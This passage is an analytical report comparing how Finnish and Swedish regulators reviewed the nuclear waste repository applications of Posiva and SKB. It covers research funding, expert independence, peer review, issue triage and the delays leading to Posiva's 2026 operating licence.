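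Some projects had weaknesses that their value as training did not make up for. One study of microbes in bentonite used experimental conditions so different from those in a repository that the results were of hardly any use for the safety case. Some of the microbiology projects had mixed the clay into a slurry or added nutrients to speed up reactions. In another project, researchers studying radioactive carbon in the rock appeared to have left Finland. The evaluators considered the topic relevant, but further funding would not have served the aim of keeping expertise in the country.

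Dubois and colleagues also criticised a project on radium, partly because radium contributes little to the dose in Posiva's safety case. That test is sensible if the only aim is to support Posiva's calculations, but a regulator has to consider whether the developer has dismissed the wrong substance. In SKI's SITE-94 assessment, radium-226 caused the highest potential dose. The site and assumptions were different, so this does not show that Posiva was wrong, but it gives a regulator good reason to want someone who understands radium.

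The evaluators likewise praised the canister research but doubted the practical value of studying the choice of material when approval of the repository was expected soon. Yet STUK still had four years of review ahead, and copper corrosion was the most disputed technical question in Sweden. The 2017 evaluation, by contrast, had encouraged research that would challenge the developer's safety case.

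### Too distant to be useful

Posiva did not become much more involved under KYT2022's wider remit. Dubois and colleagues wrote that the company "appeared to be disengaged from the research evaluation process entirely", although much of the research seemed relevant to it. STUK's staff seemed to see their role in the follow-up groups mainly as judging finished work. In one project on the structure of rock, STUK was interested in the results but took little active part in the research.

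Projects did better when researchers and users met informally. Two teams, one studying the properties of spent fuel and the other how radionuclides move through rock, arranged their own discussions with Posiva and the power companies. The evaluators thought both had benefited, and recommended involving users from the start, when researchers choose their research questions.

Following this advice would make the research more useful but could make it less independent. A developer that helps frame a question may steer it towards improving the design rather than testing whether the design is safe. STUK could reduce this risk by leading the projects meant to train reviewers, but it would have to find the time when its waste specialists were about to start on Posiva's operating licence application.

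The evaluators were more worried about the research organisations' influence than about the developer's. In SAFIR2022, organisations that received funding also sat on the management board. They had no direct part in awarding grants, but Dubois and colleagues thought this at least looked like a conflict of interest. University researchers felt it was hard to compete with VTT, which had its own publicly funded laboratories. SAFER2028 removed the research organisations from its management group, although some of them warned that this could mean fewer new ideas and less contact with users.

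KYT2018 awarded money for one year at a time and never before March, which caused problems for doctoral students, whose degrees take three or four years. KYT2022 introduced "excellence" projects, which do not have to reapply every year, and SAFER2028 added a doctoral network with longer funding. KYT2022 also gave training and publications equal weight when choosing projects. The evaluators thought this could work against training, because senior researchers find it easier to publish.

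Dubois and colleagues report that a national survey in 2017 found that Finland had too few people with master's degrees in the field. KYT2022 ran another survey of competence in nuclear waste management in 2022, the year before SAFER2028 began. Such surveys matter because the number of theses does not show whether new graduates are in the subjects where reviewers are about to retire.

### Research that the Swedish regulators commissioned

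SKI, SSI and later SSM used research more directly. When their staff or advisers saw a gap in SKB's work, the regulators could pay an academic or a consultant to study it. They did not need SKB's agreement on the topic, and a study could address a question that would come up in the licensing review.

SKI commissioned studies in response to INSITE's concerns, such as the one on vertical boreholes. These studies gave the reviewers methods and data that did not come from SKB's analysis, while SKB was still drilling. A Finnish-style programme with a yearly call for proposals would have had difficulty responding as quickly.

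The commissioned 2001 study of groundwater flow from inland areas did not change the choice of site, but it allowed SKI to consider an argument against SKB's coastal sites before SKB submitted an application.

The simplified groundwater models took more than twenty years to develop, from a first crude version in 1996 to the one that Geier and colleagues compared with SKB's models of Forsmark. A regulator therefore has to start this kind of research before an application arrives.

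As the 1996 commission had pointed out, the weakness of the Swedish approach was that it did not maintain a workforce. A consultant who finishes a study may not be available when the review begins.

SSM now treats the supply of skilled people as a research priority in its own right. In 2026 it invited proposals in four areas, including skills supply and the final disposal of nuclear waste, according to its *New wide call to strengthen research in nuclear power, waste management*. It planned to spend SEK 81 million between 2026 and 2031, an average of SEK 13.5 million, or about €1.2 million, a year at 11 kronor to the euro. That is a sixth of what the Finnish fund gives SAFER2028, but the call is only part of SSM's research spending, so the real difference is smaller. One of the funding sources is open to foreign institutions, which suits a regulator that has long relied on experts from abroad.

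### Findings or people

These programmes seem to have mattered more for the experts they trained than for their findings. Joel Geier, for example, worked on SITE-94 in the 1990s and was still advising the regulators in both countries during the licensing reviews of the 2010s. None of the Swedish studies described here overturned SKB's case for Forsmark, and the users of the Finnish programmes did not value them mainly for their results.

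The Finnish evidence is less direct. Dubois and colleagues report that graduates go to both STUK and the industry, but neither they nor Kyllönen and Rasilainen say how many go to each. KYT2018 produced three doctorates a year. If one in four of those graduates joined STUK and stayed for 30 years, STUK would eventually have about 22 of them, which is a lot for a regulator of its size. If nearly all went to the companies, the fee would mostly pay to train experts for the industry that STUK regulates.

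Even then, STUK would benefit from the programme through VTT. KYT funds part of VTT's research between licence applications, and STUK hired VTT to help review Posiva's construction application in 2013. Finland therefore has something close to the technical support organisation that the 1996 commission found missing in Sweden. The arrangement keeps experienced people available and gives them a reason to learn the subject before STUK needs their help.

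Training experts through research programmes does not make them independent of the developer. Kyllönen and Rasilainen describe Finland's nuclear research organisations as an important asset for STUK and the ministries, but also for the power companies and Posiva. When STUK hires an expert from one of these organisations, it still has to find out who else that person has worked for.

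## Hiring outside experts and keeping them independent

Few people outside STUK and SSM knew enough to review a safety case, and many of them had worked for SKB or Posiva, or for an organisation that had. Each regulator therefore had to decide how to hire experts and which past work should rule them out.

### Consultants, institutes and permanent bodies

Sweden's regulators had no technical support organisation, so they built up a network of foreign academics and consultants. They still had no such organisation in 2023, when SSM described its system at a workshop in Oslo. *Setting up a National Technical Support Organization for Nuclear Safety and Security* (Sneve, 2024) reports that SSM's own specialists did part of the work and that SSM drew on private companies, foreign partners and seven universities for the rest. Sweden had hardly discussed creating a separate support organisation.

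Finland's regulator, STUK, used both the national research centre, VTT, and individual experts from abroad. After Posiva applied for the decision in principle in May 1999, STUK asked VTT, the Geological Survey of Finland and two university laboratories to comment. It also hired ten international experts, who wrote a joint opinion and nine reports on particular subjects. VTT's manufacturing specialists contributed two more documents, on how Posiva would make the canister and how long it would last. *Posiva's application for a Decision in Principle concerning a disposal facility* (Ruokola 2000) lists all sixteen documents as appendices to STUK's appraisal. When Posiva applied in 2012 to build the repository, STUK again signed agreements with VTT and with foreign experts.

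Some other countries keep a permanent organisation for such work. The European project SITEX compared their arrangements in 2012 and 2013. France's radiation protection and nuclear safety institute, IRSN, led the project, which had 15 participating organisations, including SSM. *Recent approaches for stakeholder involvement* (Salzer, Mršková and colleagues, 2013) describes its aim as a lasting network of experts who are independent of the companies that build repositories and have their own skills and analytical tools. The table shows where the regulators' main experts were based, according to SITEX (2014).

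| Where the experts worked | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inside the regulator | Sweden (SSM), Canada (CNSC), Switzerland (ENSI) |
| In a subsidiary of the regulator | Belgium (Bel V) |
| In a separate body with an official duty to support the regulator | France (IRSN), Germany (GRS) |
| In research institutes and companies | Czech Republic (UJV), Lithuania (LEI), Netherlands (NRG), Slovakia (DECOM) |

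A permanent body can start work as soon as an application arrives and can train young staff between applications, but it needs enough work to keep them busy. Türkiye set up such a body, NÜTED, in 2018, and Sneve reports that it grew to about 100 people within two years. NÜTED had to help inspect the construction of four reactors, which is far more work than reviewing a repository. A body that only reviewed repositories would have to stay small or look for other clients, perhaps including the developer.

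The SITEX partners proposed that members of the network train each other's staff, lend specialists for a limited time to countries that needed them, and share models and laboratories. This would help small regulators fill gaps. However, the more often countries use the same specialist, the less one country's review can serve as a check on another's.

### How SSM's contracts changed in 2011

Until SKB applied, the Swedish regulators hired outside experts by single tender, asking one supplier for an offer without inviting competitors. Once the formal review began, SSM had to follow Sweden's full public procurement rules. The change affected the whole review because SSM relied heavily on contractors.

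SSM first invited bids for framework agreements, which set the terms for later work in a given field. Anyone could bid, and SSM had to choose suppliers by competence and cost, without favouring those it had used before. An agreement did not guarantee work, because each field usually had three suppliers, who generally competed again for each assignment.

According to Strömberg and Dverstorp, SSM benefited by finding experts it had never worked with and by no longer depending on one supplier for each subject. The selection was also more open, and that openness, together with strict impartiality requirements, presumably made the choice of reviewers easier to defend in such a sensitive case.

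But procurement was slow. For each assignment, SSM had to write a specification, publish an invitation, evaluate the bids, notify the bidders and draw up a contract. Bidders could appeal to an administrative court. The process also took more staff time than SSM had expected.

The rules were also rigid. SSM had to define each assignment before discussing it with the suppliers, so a fixed timetable could exclude a highly qualified expert who was busy in those months. After work began, SSM and its experts discussed scientific details less than before. INSITE's members had met SKI's staff for days at a time and could change direction as they learned more, which is difficult under a fixed specification. SSM may have recovered some of this contact in 2013, when it held five workshops for experts in related fields. At one, specialists in groundwater chemistry and groundwater flow discussed how fast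 copper would corrode.

The review of SR-Site's main report shows how long an assignment could take to arrange. SKB applied in March 2011. Judging by the reference numbers on the published review, SSM registered the framework agreement later that year and the assignment in 2012, so at least nine months passed before the reviewer could start on the document that most other reviews would refer to. The review came out in August 2012.

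STUK invited bids from experts in July 2012, almost six months before Posiva applied, and announced the result in April 2013. STUK's *Invitation to tender* (2012) offered work from 2013 to 2015, mostly in the first two years. Experts would receive most tasks by email and work remotely, visiting Helsinki or the ONKALO tunnels when necessary. SKB had announced in June 2009 that it would apply to build at Forsmark, so SSM might have saved several months by starting equally early.

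### What the experts delivered

SSM published its contractors' work as Technical Notes. Each carried the expert's name and a statement that the author's views did not necessarily match SSM's. During the first phase of the review, which lasted until the end of 2012, each expert examined one area and could raise any important problem in it.

In one of these assignments, David Bennet of the British consultancy TerraSalus reviewed the main report. He had to judge the quality of SKB's reporting, suggest what else SSM should ask SKB for, and propose critical subjects for closer study. *Initial Review of SR-Site Main Report* (Bennet 2012) works through questions from SSM's guidelines for the first phase, such as whether any information was obviously missing. Its appendices list questions for SKB and topics on which SSM and its experts would need to do substantial further work.

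Bennet thought SKB's method was sound and included all the steps he expected. But he could not tell from the main report how SKB had estimated the number of deposition holes in which the clay might erode and the canister fail, and SKB's main risk scenario depended on that estimate. An independent team would have to go through the supporting reports to check it, and Bennet found it unclear which of the hundreds of cited documents were part of the safety case. For example, SKB's central report on corrosion cited a 1986 paper for a method of calculating how dissolved substances move, although SKB had a much newer report that tested where the method was valid.

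He also noticed a process that SKB might have missed. If water enters a canister, the iron insert corrodes, and the corrosion products could mechanically affect what is left of the canister. A reviewer hired only to repeat SKB's dose calculations would have had little reason to raise this.

For the second phase, SSM wrote about 30 new, more tightly specified assignments on issues that its staff thought needed more work. Narrow assignments can produce deeper answers, but only to questions SSM already knows to ask, so SSM depended on the broad first phase to find things that both SKB and its own staff had overlooked.

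Every Technical Note was public, so SKB, the municipalities and SKB's critics could see what advice SSM had received, including any it did not follow. But the notes did not form a single opinion, so SSM's staff had to reconcile them.

STUK had its outside experts do more of that work. For the construction application, the members of its core group on the rock each filled in the same review template, and their subjects overlapped considerably. The members met in May 2014 to agree on the main issues. Neil Chapman, STUK's key consultant for this area, then merged the individual reviews into one report, which the others approved. Chapman and colleagues sorted their requests by when Posiva would have to act: before building the disposal tunnels, before applying to operate the repository, or during its longer-term research.

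A merged report gives the regulator a list it can use, and the experts have already settled many of their differences. But the key consultant strongly influences what goes in, and a minority view can be left out. Chapman and colleagues condensed the individual reviews considerably. STUK had attached both the experts' separate reports and their joint opinion to its appraisal in 2000.

### Deciding who is independent

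An expert who helped write a safety case cannot judge it impartially, and one who hopes for work from the developer may be reluctant to criticise it. The European network of technical support organisations (ETSON, 2013) advises that nobody should assess work they took part in. To apply this principle, a regulator has to decide how far back to look and whether to count the work of an expert's colleagues.

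SSM answered these questions in detail for an international review of SR-Site. The Swedish government had asked the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) to organise it, and SSM wrote the terms. Dverstorp (2011), in *Terms of Reference for an International Peer Review*, set three tests for members of the team:

- They must not have worked for SKB, its subsidiaries or Posiva in the past two years, whether directly or as a subcontractor.
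- They should not have contributed significantly to either company's safety case in the past four years.
- If their company or unit had worked for SKB or Posiva in the past two years, they should show that they were independent of that work.

The NEA had to report any suspected conflict of interest to SSM before completing the team, and to tell SSM if a member became involved with SKB or Posiva during the review. Including Posiva made sense because someone who had helped it develop KBS-3 would in effect be reviewing their own work in SKB's application.

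The time limits were a compromise, since longer ones would have excluded more people with a stake in the design but also some of those who understood it best. Dverstorp's general rule excluded anyone who had helped develop the disposal method or the safety case, and it gave no date. The specific tests were looser. An expert who stopped working on SKB's safety case in early 2007 would have passed them in April 2011. The tests also did not stop anyone from working for SKB after the review, so they did little to prevent the hope of future contracts from influencing a review.

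STUK's invitation to tender had a simpler requirement that experts be independent of the power companies responsible for Finland's nuclear waste, of Posiva and of Posiva's partners. VTT as a whole would have had difficulty meeting that condition. It advertises contract research for both nuclear regulators and industry. It has also joined a consortium with Posiva Solutions, Posiva's consulting company, to help Norway plan the disposal of its waste, under an agreement that Nuclear Engineering International values at €40 million.

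This gives VTT a financial reason to stay on good terms with Posiva, though it does not show that VTT's reviewers favoured the company. But if STUK had excluded VTT, it would have lost much of the expertise that Finland's research programme had paid for.

Applying the rule to individuals makes it more practical in a small country. Sneve's account of the Oslo workshop mentions support organisations that work for both the regulator and industry but bar staff who advise the regulator from working on the same issue for an operator. This prevents experts from reviewing their own work, but they may still have to criticise a colleague or one of their employer's clients. ETSON therefore also recommends that such organisations be able to avoid or suspend assessments that commercial pressure could affect.

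### The NEA's review of SR-Site

*The International Peer Review under Aegis of the OECD/NEA* (Pescatore, 2014) lists the ten people the NEA picked for its review, including one from its own staff. Michael Sailer of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, chaired the group. Others came from universities in Zurich and Tokyo, a German materials research institute, the US nuclear regulator and nuclear organisations in several countries. SSM's terms provided for 1 to 1.5 person-years of work in total, or five to eight weeks for each member.

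The team first met in Stockholm in May 2011, two months after SKB applied. It sent SKB three rounds of written questions and returned in December for five days of hearings and visits. SSM arranged all contact between the team and SKB, and SSM's staff and consultants observed the December meeting. Before the NEA published the report in June 2012, SKB and SSM could correct factual errors but could not comment on the conclusions. SSM put videos of the question sessions on its website.

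The team concluded that SR-Site was "sufficient and credible for the licensing decision at hand" and found no major omissions. It wanted SKB to pay more attention to producing the barriers on an industrial scale and assuring their quality. It also recommended a full programme of tests and monitoring to confirm SKB's assumptions about safety.

The review behind this strong endorsement was limited. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2012) explains that the team did not check calculations or individual parameter values in detail. Members relied on their own expertise and their knowledge of good practice in other countries. They did not judge whether SKB complied with Swedish regulations, which was SSM's job, and their review was not a formal part of the licensing process. SSM reached its own conclusion five and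 a half years later.

The team also found that readers could generally trace how SKB had reached its overall conclusions, whereas Bennet could not trace one of the most important estimates. Both can be true because the team read supporting reports and questioned SKB, while Bennet judged the main report. Still, a government that had read only the team's summary would not have learned how hard that estimate was to check.

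The impartiality tests also did not cover one kind of common interest. Two members worked for Andra and ENRESA, which are responsible for disposing of nuclear waste in France and Spain, as SKB is in Sweden. They knew from experience what developing a repository involves, but a harshly critical review of SKB could have made their own employers' projects harder to defend. Members took part as individuals, and the chairman and the US regulator had less reason to worry about this. A more basic problem is that a comparison with international practice cannot reveal a mistake that every country is making.

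### The same reviewers in both countries

All four members of STUK's core group on the rock had also served on INSITE. Three of them, Bath, Geier and Stephansson, also wrote Technical Notes for SSM on SR-Site, so they advised both regulators on the most important nuclear waste disposal applications the two countries had received. This broke none of the impartiality tests, which concerned work for developers.

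Their experience in one country was useful in the other, because SKB and Posiva used many of the same methods.

One example is the Posiva Flow Log, a tool that measures how much water flows into a borehole from the surrounding fractures. Posiva used the measurements to calibrate its model of groundwater flow. Chapman and colleagues pointed out that Posiva and SKB were almost the only organisations using the tool, and that it had been tested less than older methods. They thought it might count some inflows twice, and did not yet accept it as a fully qualified instrument. Someone who knew only one of the projects might have taken the other company's use of the tool as evidence that it was reliable.

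The disadvantage is that the two reviews were less independent than they appeared. Suppose that both safety cases contain the same serious flaw, and that each country's reviewer has a probability $p$ of missing it. If the correlation between their mistakes is $\rho$, the probability that both miss it is

$$P = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.2$, two independent reviewers would both miss the flaw 4 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12 per cent. If one person reviews both cases and makes the same mistakes each time, it is 20 per cent, and the second review adds nothing. These values are illustrative. The true correlation was probably well below 1, because the reviewers saw different data from the two sites and worked alongside other experts.

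SSM reduced the risk by commissioning second opinions. Strömberg and Dverstorp cite two reviews of groundwater chemistry, one by Bath and one by McMurry and Bertetti. Geier and Black both wrote about groundwater flow. Backers and Stephansson examined how an earthquake could move the rock around the canisters, and so did Ofoegbu and Smart. None of the second reviewers had belonged to INSITE or STUK's core group.

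STUK also hired specialists in fields such as earthquakes, rock structure and future climates. They discussed some of their findings with Posiva at workshops, and the core group included the workshops' conclusions in its merged report. The new reviewers' opinions therefore reached the published report through people who had followed Posiva for over a decade. In Sweden such opinions appeared separately, which makes disagreement between old and new reviewers easier to see.

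The overlap was in the study of the rock, so we can infer little from it about how independent the two countries' reviews of the canister were. SSM's sources on the canister included a review co-written by the corrosion researcher Szakálos, whose experiments had challenged SKB's view of how copper behaves in water without oxygen. Checking whether experts have worked for SKB or Posiva does not show whether they are committed to a theory of their own, so Szakálos may have been no more neutral than someone who had worked for SKB. But he was unlikely to share the company's assumptions, and SSM could compare his advice with that of its other experts.

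## From reviewers' comments to a licensing verdict

SSM and STUK each received far more comments from their reviewers than they could pass on to their governments. Most comments concerned one component or one calculation, but each government needed to know whether the whole repository would be safe enough to license. Each regulator first tried to answer that question with a long list of issues, but found the list of little help.

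### SSM's questions to SKB

SSM divided its review into an initial phase, a main phase and a reporting phase. In the first, from March 2011 to the end of 2012, it checked whether SKB's application was complete and good enough to review in depth. While its experts and the NEA's team carried out their first reviews, SSM consulted other Swedish organisations and gave the Land and Environment Court its opinion on whether the application was complete. According to Strömberg and Dverstorp, SSM concluded that the application met the basic requirements and moved on to the issues most critical for safety.

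A regulator that works in this order can send back an application with large gaps before paying specialists to study the details. SSM could also use what it learned in the first phase to choose about 30 expert assignments for the second.

When reviewers found something missing or unclear, SSM sent SKB a request for complementary information, a formal question that the applicant must answer before the review can conclude. It had sent about 60 by early 2014. Some required only a minor clarification, while others combined several issues from one field and led to new literature studies or calculations. A few about the copper canister led to new research. SKB had answered almost all of the requests by the end of 2013, though some supporting documents were still missing. SSM put the requests and answers on its website, mostly in Swedish.

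A single unanswered request could hold up other work. Participants in the 2013 workshop on copper corrosion left out localised corrosion, which is concentrated in small spots, because SSM was still waiting for SKB to provide information that SSM considered necessary.

Strömberg and Dverstorp also thought the method had a limit, because requests from different stages of the review began to overlap and further rounds would have become tedious and complicated. If SSM's staff still did not understand part of the safety case after a written answer, they could meet SKB's staff instead, as they did for the canister and the surface environment. SSM kept notes of these meetings so that others could trace the discussions.

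The other workshops of 2013 covered earthquakes, damage to the rock, the surface environment, and whether SKB had chosen the right scenarios and left nothing out. SSM's staff then held a series of internal meetings, most of them organised by period instead of by discipline. One covered the first 1,000 years after closure, another the time up to 100,000 years, and a third the time after that. Swedish requirements are stricter for the early periods, so this let the staff compare each period with the rules that applied to it. It also made specialists in rock, clay and groundwater discuss the state of the repository in the same period.

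### Red, yellow and green issues

SSM's first database of issues was too elaborate to guide the review, and by 2014 SSM expected to use it only as a final check that its report had left nothing out. The database listed the issues, but reviewers also needed to know which ones could change the verdict, so SSM replaced it with a smaller database that sorted issues on that basis.

A red issue could on its own determine whether SKB met the requirements, and a yellow issue could do so in combination with others. A green issue was not critical for compliance but was delicate for some other reason. Reviewers dealt with all other issues within their own fields and did not enter them in the database.

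The yellow category is useful because the main Swedish limit applies to the repository's total risk. The annual risk of harm to a representative person in the most exposed group may not exceed one in a million. Suppose that three unresolved issues could each add 0.4 in a million. None would exceed the limit alone, but together they would:

$$3 \times 0.4 \times 10^{-6} = 1.2 \times 10^{-6} > 10^{-6}.$$

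These numbers are invented, and many issues, such as a poorly documented assumption, have no number. But a regulator that looked only for single fatal flaws could miss a case like this.

Any of SSM's own reviewers could propose a red issue, but they had to consult the rest of the internal review group, which might downgrade the issue after considering its effect on the repository as a whole. If the group agreed that it was red, the reviewers had to take it up with SSM's management. An outside expert who had found a serious flaw would presumably have needed to convince one of SSM's reviewers first.

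This procedure made it harder for specialists to exaggerate the importance of their own subjects. In Strömberg and Dverstorp's view, it also helped SSM reach a common position. But a cautious group or a management in a hurry could downgrade an issue that deserved to stay red, and outsiders would not know, because SSM did not publish the grades. It expected them to change as it learned more. The public could read what each expert had advised and what SSM had asked SKB, but not which issues SSM thought might cause the application to fail. A regulator could avoid this problem by publishing the history of the grades after its verdict, when they can no longer change.

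### STUK's review plan

STUK had similar trouble with its list of concerns, so it organised its review plan by safety requirement instead. Heinonen and colleagues explain that the plan divided broad topics, such as the disposal site and its natural barrier, into review areas, and each area into narrower review topics. STUK covered the safety of the encapsulation plant and Posiva's management only in general terms, because it already had detailed regulations for them. It used most of the plan to guide reviewers on safety after closure, where nobody had enough experience to write such detailed regulations.

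A plan built on requirements also makes gaps easier to see. A requirement that no reviewer has examined leaves an empty place in the plan, whereas a list of concerns contains only what somebody has already noticed. But reviewers who follow the plan closely may overlook a danger that the requirements do not mention. SSM had some protection against this because its experts could raise any important problem during the first phase.

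STUK began its review in early 2013 by checking whether Posiva had supplied everything the regulations required. Most of the application went straight to detailed review. As well as reviewing the documents, STUK inspected Posiva's organisation, procedures and suppliers, which gave it a more realistic view of how far the work had progressed.

### The rock classification from 2014 to 2026

In the merged report of STUK's core group on the rock, Chapman and colleagues listed six issues Posiva had to address before building in the rock meant for disposal. These included unclear design requirements, an inadequate model of the stress in the rock and gaps in the monitoring programme.

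The group had intended to separate work due before the operating licence application from longer-term research, but found this difficult because some questions needed "sufficient progress" by then and nobody could judge in advance what would be sufficient. So the group put both kinds of work in one list and marked the tasks that had a definite deadline. The list included the effect of the fuel's heat on fractures and the possibility that a long warm period would let fresh water reach the clay.

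One of the six urgent subjects was the rock suitability classification, the criteria Posiva uses to decide where to put canisters. Posiva applies it in stages, first to place the repository and finally to accept or reject individual deposition holes. The aim is to avoid fractures that could slip in an earthquake or carry too much water. This matters because a canister in a hole with high flow may fail long before the others.

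In 2014 the group considered the classification well conceived but "at an early and consequently immature stage". It was unsure how Posiva had derived the limits on water flowing into tunnels and holes, and how Posiva would measure the flow. Posiva also needed a routine way to examine the damaged rock that excavation leaves in tunnel floors. The group asked for rules on marginal cases and for fixed points at which Posiva would have to pause, so that STUK could time its inspections to them.

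The group wanted Posiva to clarify the inflow limits before STUK approved the construction application, and to do further work on the method before digging into the disposal rock. It accepted that nobody could use the method with full confidence until Posiva had a lot of experience underground. Posiva would therefore have to test the method repeatedly in the first deposition tunnels.

STUK's statement to the ministry closely followed the last part of this advice. Posiva had to prove that the classification was reliable while it was building the first deposition tunnels, and STUK would check how well the method worked when it supervised the placement of the tunnels. The statement contains no separate condition on the inflow limits, though STUK may have covered them in the more detailed decision it sent to Posiva.

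STUK continued to follow up the requirements it had set in 2015 and gave them their own section in its oversight report for 2020. It also checked Posiva's plans before Posiva started excavating the first disposal tunnels. Posiva has drilled test holes since 2022, and in late August 2026 it drilled the first hole intended for a canister of spent fuel, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026).

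When STUK explained the delays to its operating licence review in 2025, it mentioned the clay, the documents and the test runs, but not the rock classification. Posiva therefore seems to have satisfied STUK on the classification, although more than a decade passed between the experts' criticism and the first hole.

### The verdicts of 2015 and 2018

In February 2015 STUK told the ministry that Posiva's facility "can be constructed to be safe". It approved the safety case and the other main documents, and said that nothing in the studies of Olkiluoto counted against the site. In its separate review of the safety case, STUK (2015) found that Posiva had analysed safety after closure well enough for the construction stage, using methods that were generally up to international standards. But STUK wanted clearer arguments and less uncertainty about how the barriers would perform. It gave Posiva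 different deadlines for different questions.

| Question still open in 2015 | When Posiva had to answer it |
|---|---|
| How would other radioactive waste at the site affect the spent fuel repository? | Before building the disposal facility |
| Can Posiva install the canisters, clay and plugs as precisely as the design requires? | Before excavating the deposition tunnels |
| Does the rock classification work reliably? | While building the first deposition tunnels |
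| How will the copper, the buffer and the backfill perform over time? | Before applying to operate |
| What would happen if a chain reaction started in a canister? | Before applying to operate |

STUK was stricter than its experts on the first of these questions. Posiva planned a cavern for less-radioactive waste, with a large amount of cement in it, above part of the spent fuel repository. Chapman and colleagues had asked for a combined assessment as part of the operating licence application, but STUK wanted an estimate of the combined effects before construction.

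Posiva's analysis could not completely rule out a chain reaction in the distant future. Posiva had made extremely cautious assumptions about how the inside of a canister would change shape, and STUK considered a chain reaction highly unlikely. STUK accepted the analysis for construction but required Posiva to continue the work and examine what the consequences of a chain reaction would be.

On 23 January 2018, SSM judged that SKB had the potential to meet the safety requirements and recommended that the government grant the licence. In making the recommendation, SSM assumed that SKB would develop its safety analysis further and that SSM would review it again at each later step.

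Some of the work left for those steps resembled Posiva's. According to Strömberg and Dverstorp, in 2014 SKB still had to develop a practical method for rejecting deposition holes with high flow, and it could not test the method in the deep rock until it had a licence.

The Land and Environment Court gave its opinion on the same day. Because of the dispute over copper corrosion, it wanted SKB to provide more evidence on the canister before the government approved the repository, while SSM thought SKB could do the remaining work during the later steps. The court and SSM had considered much of the same evidence, so they disagreed partly about how much a government needs to know before it grants the first licence.

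### When a question can wait

A regulator has good reason to postpone a question when the next stage of a project will help answer it and the regulator can still refuse permission before anything dangerous happens. Posiva's rock classification met both conditions. Nobody could test it fully without digging deposition tunnels, and the tunnels would hold no spent fuel during the tests. If the method had failed, Posiva would have lost time and money.

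The chain reaction analysis is a less clear case, because it consists mainly of calculations and Posiva could have improved it without excavating anything. Postponing it did no harm, since Posiva could not put fuel in a canister without an operating licence, but it gave STUK more to review later.

SKB's canister was harder to judge. SKB would learn more about the groundwater around the canisters by digging at Forsmark, but little about how copper behaves, which researchers study mainly in laboratories. SSM kept the power to stop the project before any fuel went underground, but by then SKB would have spent more money and SSM would find it harder to refuse. Waiting also has drawbacks, because the fuel has to stay in interim storage, closer to the surface than the repository, and people have to look after it.

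Postponement can also hide reviewers' inability to decide. If they disagree about whether the evidence is good enough, they can usually still agree to ask for more work. Warning signs include a condition that does not specify what result would settle the matter and a deadline that the regulator keeps extending.

Parts of STUK's 2015 assessment had the first weakness. STUK told Posiva to remedy deficiencies in how it demonstrated the performance of the clay and copper, but the assessment did not specify how much evidence would be enough. The omission was hard to avoid, because nobody could predict what the research would find. It also meant Posiva could apply for its operating licence and then discover that STUK was not yet satisfied.

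### The operating licence review

Posiva applied on 30 December 2021 for a licence to run the encapsulation plant and the repository from March 2024 to the end of 2070. STUK first checked whether Posiva had supplied enough material, and decided in May 2022 that it could begin the review. One of the first documents it approved was the plan for decommissioning the facility, according to World Nuclear News' *Review of Finnish used fuel disposal facility licence begins*. The table shows how the delay built up.

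| Deadline for STUK's opinion | What happened | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | The ministry's first deadline | None |
| End of 2024 | STUK requested an extension in January 2024 | 12 months |
| End of 2025 | The ministry granted a second extension in late 2024 | 12 months |
| End of June 2026 | The ministry granted a third extension | 6 months |
| None | STUK gave its opinion on 4 August 2026 | About 1 month |

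In January 2025 STUK reported in a press release, *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* (2025), that Posiva's material had deficiencies and inconsistencies and that it was waiting for answers to several questions. Posiva was also still making technical changes to the disposal systems. It had to describe even the smallest change in detail, and STUK then had to consider its effect on safety after closure. STUK nevertheless thought it could finish well before the end of 2025 if everything went to plan.

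World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end* reports that updates from Posiva then delayed the work more than STUK had expected. Posiva had begun a trial run of the facility, without spent fuel, in August 2024. In early 2025 STUK required Posiva to establish the state of the systems and tests for the whole facility. Months later STUK had still not received most of the test reports for systems important to safety, so it could not assess the trial run as a whole.

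STUK was also worried about Posiva's organisation. It saw signs that schedule pressure might lead Posiva to go ahead before fully taking account of its plans or of nuclear requirements. In autumn 2024 STUK began to supervise the organisation more closely, and in 2025 it started using incident-investigation methods to find the causes of what it had observed. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, welcomed the extra scrutiny.

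A more serious technical question remained at the end of 2025. Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans with another material, and STUK still had to assess how the new clay would affect long-term safety. According to World Nuclear News, STUK had also found uncertainties in the safety case and needed to analyse their effects. In 2015, STUK had told Posiva to settle the clay's performance, among other subjects, before applying. Changing the material reopened part of that question, so the delay does not necessarily mean that Posiva had neglected it.

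### Posiva's share of the delay and STUK's

Most of the causes STUK gave lay with Posiva, which supplied incomplete documents, changed its design during the review and submitted test reports late. Reviewers who had finished with one version had to return to the subject when an update arrived.

These explanations come mainly from STUK, which had an interest in showing that it was not causing the delay. Posiva did not publicly blame STUK, but it was waiting for STUK's opinion and had reason to avoid criticizing it. The explanations also mostly concern 2024 and 2025, so they are weaker evidence of why STUK missed the first deadline.

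STUK contributed to the delay in at least two ways. In May 2022 it accepted the application for review, but Posiva was still correcting the material three years later. With a stricter check at the start, STUK might have sent more of it back, as it did with some documents in 2013. That would have spared the reviewers some repeated work, but the project as a whole might have taken just as long. STUK also needed time to review each update, and at the end of June 2026 it was still finalising its assessment. It therefore seems to have been largely responsible for the last month or so of the delay.

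More reviewers might have shortened the time between Posiva's answers and STUK's next questions. Nobody can estimate by how much, or divide the 31 months of delay precisely between the two organisations, without knowing how long each document waited at STUK and at Posiva.

The delay probably postponed the first disposal by much less than 31 months. Posiva had applied for a licence that would start in March 2024, but in August 2026 it still had to finish testing the encapsulation plant and especially the underground facilities. Even if STUK had given a favourable opinion in 2023, Posiva would have had to complete these tests before disposing of any fuel.

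### The 2026 verdict and the next stage in Sweden

On 4 August 2026 STUK concluded that the facility met the safety requirements and that there was no obstacle to a licence on radiation or nuclear safety grounds. Its assessment covered the operation of the facility, safety after closure and Posiva's readiness. The government granted the licence on 22 October. World Nuclear News reports that the licence allows Posiva to dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel, which would fill about 3,300 canisters. Posiva had proposed 9,000 tonnes in 2012, when its plans included fuel from a fourth reactor at Olkiluoto.

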